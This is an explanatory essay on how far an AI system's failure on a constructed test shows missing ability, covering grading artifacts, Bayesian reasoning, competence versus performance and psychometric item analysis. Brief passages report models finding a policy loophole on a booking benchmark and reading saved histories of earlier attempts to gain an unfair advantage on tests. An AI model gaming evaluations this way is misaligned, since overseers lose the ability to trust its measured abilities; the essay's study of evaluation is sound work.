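# When an AI system's failure on a constructed test should count against it

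## What a failed test can show

Much of what people know about AI systems comes from constructed tests, which are tasks people make to measure a system rather than tasks it is given in ordinary use. A failure on such a test can mean that the system lacks the construct, which is the ability or tendency the test's makers want to measure. The same score can also be an artifact, which is a result of how someone built, ran, scored or selected the test.

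Until recently, as Barolo recounts in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), chatbots would confidently give the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". They may have been unable to count, or they may never have received the letters, and the wrong answer alone does not show which. These systems take in text in chunks, and *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) describes how the software that prepares text for GPT-4 cuts the word into pieces such as "str" and "berry". A system given these pieces has to know how each one is spelled before it can count the letters.

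### Basic vocabulary

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The prompt is the model's input, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer.

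A benchmark is a standardised test, usually a fixed set of tasks, that people use to compare systems. An item is one question or problem in a test, and the answer key records which responses count as correct.

The harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps or discards its memory, gives it tools and records its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that can act in the world as a model plus a harness, so a test score reflects both. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which systems try to reproduce published research results. A researcher found that the grading rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and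 that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic made both changes before the new score, so the two figures do not show how much each contributed, but well over half of the original failures were not failures of the model.

The letter-counting failure is more complicated than either of its two explanations suggests. Cutting a word into tokens does not have to destroy the information needed to count letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) includes a short proof that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens. A model could therefore store the number of r's in every token and add them up, which for "strawberry" means one in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues,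 2026) examined small open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 questions with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common, the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some answered "1" almost every time. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could often read off the right count, and components in the last layers made the models less likely to give it. The classifier's success does not prove that a model would ever use that information, and the experiment took the single most probable next token as the answer, which left no room for a chain of thought. Still, the results suggest that the chance-level scores were at least partly due to something other than plain inability.

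### Four claims

People hold failures against AI systems in support of quite different conclusions. Four of them come up again and again:

- the system cannot do X under any reasonable conditions (inability);
- it does not do X reliably under stated conditions (unreliability);
- it does X worse than another system does, or worse than people do (inferiority);
- it is unsafe.

Inability is the hardest to establish, because the claim covers conditions that nobody tested. One philosophical account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from Harding and Sharadin, holds that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, a failure is weak evidence of inability if the prompt never got the system to attempt the task. Repeated failures can also leave room for doubt. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026),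 a model that fails a problem 128 times out of 128 could still have a true success rate of about 2.3%. At that rate, it would have roughly a 90% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts, so it could probably still solve the problem if a computer checked each answer.

Showing that a system is unreliable takes much less evidence than showing that it is incapable. In Anthropic's example, a customer-service system that completes a booking 75% of the time will complete three in a row only 42% of the time, but it will complete at least one of the three more than 98% of the time. The failures are enough to show that an airline can't depend on the system, even though its successes prove that it can complete a booking. An average score can hide the difference between unreliability and inability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example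 with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model that always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four has a pass rate of 60%. Another model could have the same pass rate, with 24 successes in 40 attempts, by solving nine of the tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four. The first model can't do four of the tasks, at least as the test presents them, while the second can do nine but none of them reliably.

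Showing that an AI system is inferior requires a comparison, and often nobody has made one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 305 papers gave no human baseline and 146 gave one. Without a baseline, readers can't tell from a score of 60% whether people would do better. Even when two systems take the same test, a fault in the test can favour one of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated threshold but the grading required exceeding it. According to Anthropic, Claude models followed the instructions and lost marks, while models that ignored them scored better. The ranking on those tasks was backwards, at least if one wants a system to follow instructions.

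The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A system can fail at a task without being unsafe, and failure at a dangerous task may even be reassuring if it is genuine.

A single failure can be much stronger evidence for one of these claims than for another. On a benchmark that simulates customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 was handling a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than the test's makers had in mind, but the grader marked it as a failure. This failure is no evidence that the model cannot handle bookings, though it might be good evidence about whether the model keeps to the intended rules when it finds a way around them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the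 general mistake of gathering observations for one purpose and then reading them as evidence for a different claim, an inference that can fail even when the measurements are accurate.

### How much one failure is worth

How far a failure should move anyone's opinion depends on how surprising it would be if the system did have the ability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In the form that Yudkowsky explains in *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016), it works with odds:

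posterior odds = prior odds × P(fail | lacks ability) / P(fail | has ability)

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone sees the result, that the system lacks the ability, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a failure is if the system lacks the ability than if it has it. In Yudkowsky's medical example, one patient in five is sick, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones has a ratio of 3, so a positive result moves the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Most people expect a higher figure because they look at the 90% and forget the 30%.

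Suppose an AI system is as likely to lack an ability as to have it before a test. Suppose also that a system without the ability fails with probability 0.95, because it occasionally gets lucky, and a system with the ability fails with probability 0.05, because it occasionally slips. If the system fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the odds that it lacks the ability rise from 1:1 to 19:1, and the probability rises from 50% to 95%.

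A flaw in the test, such as a wrong answer key, could make every system fail. If the chance of such a flaw is 50%, the probability of failure becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 for a system without the ability and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 for a system with it. The ratio drops to about 1.9, and belief that the system lacks the ability rises only to 65%.

| Chance that the test defeats every taker | P(fail \| lacks ability) | P(fail \| has ability) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the ability is missing |
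|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.050 | 19 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.951 | 0.060 | 16 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.955 | 0.145 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.975 | 0.525 | 1.9 | 65% |

Almost all of the loss in evidence comes from the column for systems that have the ability. Making an incapable system slightly more certain to fail changes little, but if capable systems fail half the time for irrelevant reasons, a failure is only weak evidence that a system lacks the ability. If a test has probability f of being broken, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f, however well the test works otherwise.

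The 50% figure is probably far too high for a typical item on a well-kept benchmark, but it may be too low for an item that no run has ever passed. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is usually a broken task, not an incapable system. This is a rule of thumb from a company that makes such models, not a measured rate, but it suggests a check that takes little effort. If someone writes a reference solution and the grader accepts it, the task can be passed. The task may still contain obstacles that affect only some takers. For example, any literate adult can count the r's in "strawberry", but that doesn't rule out the possibility that a model has difficulty because it processes text as tokens.

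The prior odds also matter. Even odds suit a system nobody knows anything about. If a model has already solved many similar problems, odds of 1 to 9 that it lacks the ability might be more accurate. Failing a sound test with a likelihood ratio of 19 would then raise the probability that the ability is missing to only 68%.

### A hundred items with one flaw

Benchmarks often have hundreds of items, and a hundred failures would be overwhelming evidence that the ability is missing if the items were independent. Suppose each item had an independent 50% chance of being broken, so that each failure had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Ten failures would then have a combined ratio of almost 490, and belief that the ability is missing would pass 99%.

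The result is different if all ten items share one possible flaw. With probability 0.5 the whole test is broken and every system fails every item. With probability 0.5 the test is sound, and then a system without the ability fails all ten items with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, while a system with the ability almost never does. The chance of ten failures is therefore about 0.80 without the ability and 0.50 with it. The ratio is 1.6, which puts belief that the system lacks the ability at 62%, a little lower than after a single failure. With a hundred failures out of a hundred items, that belief is barely more than 50%. An incapable system should get about five of the hundred right by luck, so a score of zero begins to suggest a fault in the test. If an incapable system can't pass any item by luck, the ratio is 2 regardless of the number of items.

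Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues worked out this effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They allowed a 1% chance that the police ran a biased line-up, in which each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. With that chance of a shared fault, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even when only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The model treats a line-up as either fair or badly biased. Faults in real line-ups and AI tests come in degrees, but the direction of the result does not depend on this simplification.

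Shared faults are common in AI testing because one piece of software usually runs and grades every item. Anthropic points out that if several trials crash because a machine has too little memory, those trials are not independent. An overly strict rule for comparing decimals could likewise mark every numerical answer wrong. It helps to have evidence that does not share the fault. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal investigation, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weaker independent ones that are nominally worth the same in total. A modest doubt about the source ruins the strong piece but barely reduces the combined value of the weaker ones. By the same reasoning, failures on a few small tests with different writers, harnesses and grading methods can be better evidence about a system than failures on a thousand items from one source.

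### Successes

A success can be stronger evidence for an ability than a failure is against it. A broken answer key or a missing tool can make a capable system fail, but it does not help any system pass, so it is no reason to doubt a pass. In the example with a 50% chance that no system can pass the test, a system with the ability passes with probability 0.475 and a system without it with probability 0.025, so the ratio in favour of the ability is still 19.

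A success can also mislead, because the answers may have leaked into the training data (data contamination) or the system may have found a shortcut that does not require the ability being tested. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions before a high score can indicate a more general ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts that the benchmark is about. Tests designed for people are especially vulnerable to these problems. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that medical licensing exams and IQ tests rest on assumptions about human takers that do not hold for a machine that can memorise and retrieve on a very different scale. The test harness can also leak information, as when Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests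 by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. A 50% chance of a leak that lets everyone pass reduces the value of a success from 19 to 1.9 but does not change the value of a failure.

According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly by November 2025, but an extra r in the spelling or a made-up word could still produce a wrong count. Those examples came from a handful of deliberate attempts to trip the models up, so they show that such errors occurred but not how common they were. The paper also presents evidence that developers had by then trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, neither the earlier wrong answers nor the later right ones were good evidence of whether the models could count letters.

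## Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what a system can do under conditions that let the ability show. Performance is what it does on a given occasion, measured against a standard of success. A wrong answer is always a failure of performance, but a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still have the competence to count them.

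### From grammar to language models

The distinction comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of language in concrete situations. On this view, linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and never runs out of memory, loses concentration or slips. Only for such a speaker would performance directly reflect competence. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist has to infer the rules from imperfect evidence. Asking speakers doesn't settle what the rules are, because speakers can be wrong about the rules they follow.

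Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference between competence and performance with nested clauses. English speakers easily understand "The dog barked", but they may stumble over "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know the grammar but can't hold all the pieces in mind. By contrast, someone who speaks only English fails to understand a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language.

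Chomsky's definition is hard to apply to machines because people disagree about whether a language model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, therefore leave knowledge out. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This definition of competence leaves open which conditions are ideal. Giving the system more time seems harmless, but a calculator might do the work that the test is meant to measure.

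Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or know the material but do badly because of panic. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers readily apply this distinction to a language model's successes but hardly ever to its failures. They offer no count to support this, but they suggest a plausible motive: a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in machines without good evidence.

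### Motivation and perception in animals

Psychologists who compare species met the same problem long before AI researchers did. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, Bitterman (1975) reports that rats did worse in a maze after switching from bran mash to sunflower seeds, a less attractive reward, than rats that had run for seeds all along. But goldfish that had struck a target for 40 worms responded just as before when the reward fell to four. Goldfish may learn about rewards in a different way from rats. Or a worm may be worth more to a goldfish than a seed is to a rat. The goldfish may also have been less hungry, which is hard to rule out because nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry.

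Bitterman's solution, control by systematic variation, is to vary a condition within each species instead of trying to equate it between them. Rats rewarded on a random half of the trials usually keep responding longer after the rewards stop than rats rewarded every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, show the opposite pattern. Experimenters kept some of the fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier, and both groups showed this pattern. A difference in hunger is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the species.

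The method requires many experiments. Hunger is only one possible cause of failure, and experimenters would also have to vary the attractiveness of the reward, the effort of responding and the demands on the senses, along with their combinations. They can only sample these conditions, so they can never be quite certain that an ability is missing. That conclusion becomes more plausible when one species shows an effect and another does not across a wider range of conditions. It depends as much on the first species showing the effect as on the second failing to show it. Extra training sometimes helps rats to reverse a choice that they have learned, but more often it does not. Bitterman therefore gives little weight to the absence of this effect in two experiments with fish.

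Macphail took this caution much further in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985). He argued that when one species does worse than another, it is hard to show that the cause is intellect and not something like perception or motivation. He proposed as a null hypothesis, a default to keep until evidence overturns it, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* (1987), objected to the evidence Macphail demanded, consistent reports of certain species failing specific tasks. Researchers struggle to publish failures, typically because differences in perception and motivation make them hard to interpret. The same doubts that Macphail raised therefore kept much of the possible evidence against his hypothesis out of print. Some evidence against it has still emerged, and *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of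 Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, concludes that intelligence does vary across species.

### Errors in human reasoning

A similar dispute arose over human reasoning after psychologists in the 1970s produced many problems on which most people break the rules of logic or probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment of this kind could show people to be irrational. He argued that the standards of good reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions about what follows from what. A psychological theory of people's reasoning competence has to rest on the same intuitions, so it cannot conclude that their competence falls short of those standards. On his view, the apparent errors must come from slips, ignorance of some special technique, or experimenters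 applying the wrong standard.

One of the disputed problems concerns a taxi that causes an accident at night. In the city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi was blue. Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 41% that it was blue, but many people answer 80%. Cohen defended them, arguing that the proportion of blue taxis in a city need not be evidence about the taxi in this accident.

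Keith Stanovich and Richard West answered this style of argument in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000). They separated four reasons why people's answers might depart from the standard:

- people slip, through a lapse of attention or memory;
- the problem exceeds their computational limits;
- the experimenter applies the wrong norm;
- people read the task differently from the way the experimenter meant it.

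Like a person, an AI system can fail a test despite having the competence being tested, because of chance errors, too little computation, a wrong answer key or ambiguous instructions. A developer can often relax the computational limit by letting the model compute for longer, whereas a person can't enlarge their working memory for a test.

Stanovich and West also showed that these explanations make different predictions. If errors were only random slips, an error on one problem would not predict errors on others, but it tends to. On many problems, students with higher scores on college admission tests gave the standard answer more often, which suggests that computational limits caused some of the errors. They did not do so on problems like the taxi problem, so Cohen's complaint about the norm could still be right there. An excuse for an error can therefore be tested against evidence. The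 same method needs care with AI systems, because their failures can also correlate when test items share a fault.

### Species-fair comparisons

Firestone brought these lessons to comparisons between people and machines. A comparison is "species-fair" if success does not depend on constraints unrelated to the ability being tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall. Removing a constraint can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

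Most of Firestone's machine examples involve image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. He describes three ways to make their tests fairer.

One approach is to give machines human limits. Small changes to a picture, often too fine for the human eye to see, can make a classifier give it an absurd label. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. In one altered picture, a cat that the classifiers labeled a dog had visibly doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog.

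Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give people the same limits as the machine. Classifiers confidently label some meaningless-looking patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would probably describe bars and swirls, but a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone showed people these patterns and had them choose between the machine's label and others drawn at random from the list. People picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict, so at least some of the strange labels reflect a resemblance that people can see too. But beating chance is a modest standard, since "crossword puzzle" only has to fit better than labels like "bagel" or "starfish".

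It can also be fairer to give people and machines different materials. People can recognise an object in a cropped picture until the crop shrinks to a critical size, where their accuracy drops sharply. Classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on the same crops, but the experimenters had chosen those crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used crops chosen by testing a machine, the classifiers' accuracy also dropped sharply.

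One failure remained after all of these adjustments. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine networks on simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one of these problems, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Human limits couldn't explain the gap, because people did better. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. Firestone concludes that the difference is real for networks of that design. Those networks are now old, but newer models that handle both images and text have also struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under". Van Duijn and colleagues report that many of such models' documented weaknesses persist in 2026.

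### How language models can fall short of their competence

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always means the ability is missing. They describe three kinds of factors that can cause a language model to fail at something it can do.

Auxiliary task demands are things a test requires but is not meant to measure. For example, models often show a better grasp of grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to two sentences than when researchers ask them which sentence is better. A requirement counts as an auxiliary demand only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Researchers can establish by experiment that it makes performance worse, but whether it is independent depends on what they mean by the ability.

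Test-time computational bottlenecks are limits on how much processing a model does before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses, without writing out its steps. In one item, the model has to fill in what was too big when someone put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Only the amount of computation changed, which makes this a cleaner case than a chain of thought, where a model computes for longer but also has to put its steps into words.

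Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a network disrupts another that could have solved the problem. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks learning modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. After a network had formed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier still worsened its results on new sums until further training removed those answers. The networks were tiny and had a single task, so the study shows that interference is possible but not that it is common in large models. The letter-counting models whose last layers made the right count less likely may be closer to ordinary use.

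The idea of competence applies less clearly when a model succeeds only after researchers remove its memorised answers. Doing so changes the model itself, whereas giving it more computation changes the conditions it works under. The unaltered network still gives its users wrong sums, even if it contains a correct method for addition.

### Unfamiliar methods and idealised people

A system can also succeed and still get no credit. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a system's solution isn't general if it differs substantially from the human one. Suppose a network learns a procedure that adds any two numbers but isn't the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this network is competent at addition, while a network that looks up sums in a giant memorised table is not, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table.

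Examining a method for signs of where it will fail is not chauvinism. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers. Its method did not generalise, which would be just as much of a fault in a human driver.

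Language models learn from human writing, so people are the obvious comparison. Millière and Rathkopf accept this comparison as a starting point for research, but they reject definitions that make human biology part of a competence. If addition required neurons by definition, no computer could add, and no experiment would be relevant.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against anthropofabulation, his term for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. In some studies, human children sat in a familiar caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas, and sceptics compared the results as if the conditions were the same. Critics of AI similarly contrast the millions of examples a network needs with the single example that seems to be enough for a child. By Buckner's rough count, ten minutes with a new toy may give an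 infant tens of thousands of examples, since each new view of the toy can count as one and the brain replays experiences during sleep. The figure depends on debatable choices about what counts as an example, but a single example is clearly too low a count.

Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. An airline can require its booking system to be more accurate than a human clerk. A system that fails to meet that standard is unfit for the job, but not necessarily less competent than people.

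### Can every failure be excused?

The distinction invites a serious objection, which runs as follows:

1. To have a competence is to be able to succeed under suitable conditions.
2. Every test takes place under particular conditions, which may be unsuitable in ways that nobody has noticed.
3. Someone who believes in the competence can therefore blame any failure on the conditions.
4. If believers can blame any failure on the conditions, no failure can count against the competence.
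5. So nothing can refute a claim of competence.

Macphail's critics worried that any failure by an animal could be explained away, and Cohen came close to concluding that no experiment could show people to be incompetent at reasoning. But a possible excuse is not enough to dismiss a failure. Anyone can say that a fish failed a test because it was not hungry enough. That is a reason to discount the failure only if there is some reason to believe it, and experimenters can look for one by feeding the fish less and testing it again.

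Anyone who excuses a failure should therefore name a factor that someone can change and predict that the system will succeed once it is changed. In the earlier example, with a 50% chance of a flaw that defeats every taker, belief that the system lacked the ability stood at 65% after one failure. Suppose someone tests the excuse by identifying the suspected flaw, removing it completely and giving the system a new item. That belief rises to 97% if the system fails again and falls to about 9% if it succeeds.

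A defender can always respond to the second failure with a new excuse. But each excuse has to be plausible in its own right and be tested separately, and plausible excuses run out. This is roughly what happened when networks were tested on whether shapes were the same or different. Firestone concedes that some other test might still reveal the ability in those networks, but he no longer considers this a good reason to suspend judgement.

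Some auxiliary factors lie inside the model, and Millière and Rathkopf consider looking there the most direct way to find out whether such a factor caused a failure. If one part of the model interfered with its answers, disabling that part should improve them. These experiments require access to the model's internal parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this limits most of them to small models and narrow tasks, so outsiders often can't test whether an internal factor caused a leading commercial model to fail.

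Critics can make their claims irrefutable too. Buckner points out that whenever a system meets a standard, a critic can tighten the definition and say that the system still lacks "real" or "genuine" learning. Critics, like defenders, should therefore say in advance what results would change their minds.

### When the help supplies the ability

Removing an obstacle can remove the need for the ability that the test was meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who fails to solve a mathematical problem mentally but succeeds at once with pen and paper. If the test is about mathematics, the paper relieved a burden on memory and revealed what the student could do, but if it is about mental arithmetic, the paper let the student avoid the task. In both cases the student succeeds once the obstacle is removed, as the excuse predicts, so this success alone is not enough to excuse the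 original failure.

Language models often can't name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent, even if they learned in training who the parent is. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models reverse such facts without difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. This is good evidence that the models can grasp that the relation works in both directions, since they still have to do the reversing. It is no evidence that they can retrieve the fact in both directions from what they learned in training, because the prompt supplies it. The original failure is therefore still a sign of poor recall, but not of poor reasoning.

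Many older image classifiers answered "elephant" when given a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated what the object was, and these networks answered "cat". This shows that networks of this design can learn to rely on shape. Firestone infers that the networks could have used shape all along and that their environment had never required it. But the experiment doesn't show that the original networks already had this ability, because the new training may have created it.

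The intervention test therefore also requires that a system without the ability still fail after the change. In the numerical example, suppose the help is so generous that an incapable system would pass 95% of the time, just like a capable one. A success would then leave confidence that the ability is missing at 65%, where it was before. Researchers can check for this by giving the same help to a system that they have independent reason to think lacks the ability. If that system also passes, the first system's success does not excuse its earlier failure.

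## Difficulty that is not part of what is being measured

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits, gives a more exact description of a test that makes capable takers fail. Its central term is construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of a particular ability or trait, called the construct. Validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so a test can be called valid only for a stated purpose. For example, a mathematics exam may be a sound basis for placing students in courses but a poor one for judging their teachers. The American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies take this view of validity in the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), the leading American guidance on the subject.

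### Irrelevant difficulty and missing content

In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick set out the standard account of how validity fails, which he restated in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). One failure he describes is construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores that comes from something other than what the test is meant to measure. It can make a test easier for some takers, such as those who already know the text of a reading passage, or harder for others, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers score below what they know. The auxiliary demands described in the previous section are sources of this added difficulty.

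In AI tests, the required answer format can add difficulty that is not part of the skill being measured. *Measuring what Matters* reports that 21.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed required a structured format such as JSON, a notation that other programs can read. A model that solves a chemistry problem but leaves out a bracket may get the same zero as a model that knows no chemistry.

Construct underrepresentation is the opposite fault, in which a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME problems to measure mathematical ability therefore hardly covers calculation with large numbers.

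Irrelevant difficulty can make a model fail an item even when it has the ability the item was meant to measure. Underrepresentation leaves the failure valid but limits how far we can generalize from it. A model that fails competition problems may still be good at bookkeeping or statistics, which are also mathematics. Messick holds that every test has both faults to some degree.

### How often benchmarks define what they measure

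Nobody can tell whether a difficulty is irrelevant without knowing what the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested (a typical example is "harmlessness"), so only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want.

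These percentages are less precise than they look. Agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Still, such errors would have to be very large for clear definitions to be the norm.

The review classified 61.2% of the constructs as composites, meaning that their definitions combine several abilities. One benchmark, for example, defined "agentic capabilities" as both recognizing a user's intent and producing structured output. Under that definition, a missing bracket in the output is a failure at part of the construct, so it should count against the system.

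### Comparing takers of equal ability

Psychometricians look for irrelevant difficulty by comparing groups. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when members of two groups have the same ability but different chances of getting an item right. A difference in pass rates alone doesn't establish DIF, because one group may be better at what the test measures.

The Mantel-Haenszel method is a common way to find DIF. It sorts the takers into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and compares the groups only within each band. Suppose two families of models take a test, and each family has 50 models in a low band and 50 in a high one. On one item they do as follows:

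| Ability band | Family | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 30 | 20 |
| Low | B | 15 | 35 |
| High | A | 45 | 5 |
| High | B | 35 | 15 |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands, with N standing for the number of models in a band:

ratio = sum of (A right × B wrong / N) ÷ sum of (A wrong × B right / N)

The low band adds 30 × 35 / 100 = 10.5 to the ratio's numerator and 20 × 15 / 100 = 3 to its denominator. The high band adds 45 × 15 / 100 = 6.75 and 5 × 35 / 100 = 1.75. The ratio is 17.25 / 4.75, or about 3.6, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds of success for a model in family A are about 3.6 times those for a model of similar ability in family B, so the item favours family A well beyond what ability explains.

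Overall, family A passes this item 75% of the time and family B 50%. A gap almost as large can arise without DIF. Suppose every model in the low band has a 40% chance of passing and every model in the high band an 80% chance, whatever its family. If the high band contains 80 of family A's 100 models but only 20 of family B's 100, family A passes 72% of the time and family B 48%. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 1 because the gap comes entirely from ability.

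DIF also changes how strongly a failure indicates low ability. In the table, a model from family A fails the item 40% of the time if its ability is low and 10% of the time if it is high, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of low ability. A model from family B fails 70% and 30% of the time, so the ratio is only 2.3. Someone who began with even odds should be 80% confident of low ability after a failure by an A model but 70% confident after the same failure by a B model.

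### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the ability bands with a continuous scale. It is a family of statistical models that estimate the takers' abilities and the properties of the items together, from the record of who passed what. In its three-parameter form, the probability that a taker passes an item is

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability near the item's difficulty. The guessing parameter c is the chance that a taker with very little ability passes anyway, perhaps 0.25 on a question with four options. The two-parameter form sets c to zero. The one-parameter form, or Rasch model, also gives every item the same discrimination.

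Discrimination largely determines how strongly a failure indicates low ability. On an item of difficulty 0 with a discrimination (a) of 3, a test-taker of ability −1 fails 95% of the time and one of ability 1 fails 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 20. If a is 0.5, they fail 62% and 38% of the time, and the ratio is about 1.6. Guessing leaves these ratios unchanged, because a guessing parameter (c) of 0.25 cuts both test-takers' chances of failure by a quarter. But it lowers the likelihood ratio for a pass on the item with a = 3 from about 20 to 3.4.

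*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates under item response theory (IRT) if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. IRT ability is therefore not the same as accuracy, and anyone who claims that one model is more able than another should say which measure they are using.

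Item response theory can also identify unusual patterns of failure. A test taker who fails easy items but passes hard ones has a record that is improbable at any level of ability. In human testing, such a record can be a sign of carelessness or cheating. With an AI system, it is a reason to look for other causes before attributing the failures to a lack of ability.

### What item analysis finds in AI benchmarks

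The simplest check on an item is to correlate success on it with the score on all the others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, did this for 66 older models on 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. On a good item the correlation was 0.84. On some others it was near zero, or even negative, meaning that models with higher scores elsewhere tended to do worse on the item. Ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key could produce this pattern. Failure on such an item is no evidence of low ability, and may even be slight evidence of high ability. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, had far fewer such items, but some remained even after expert review.

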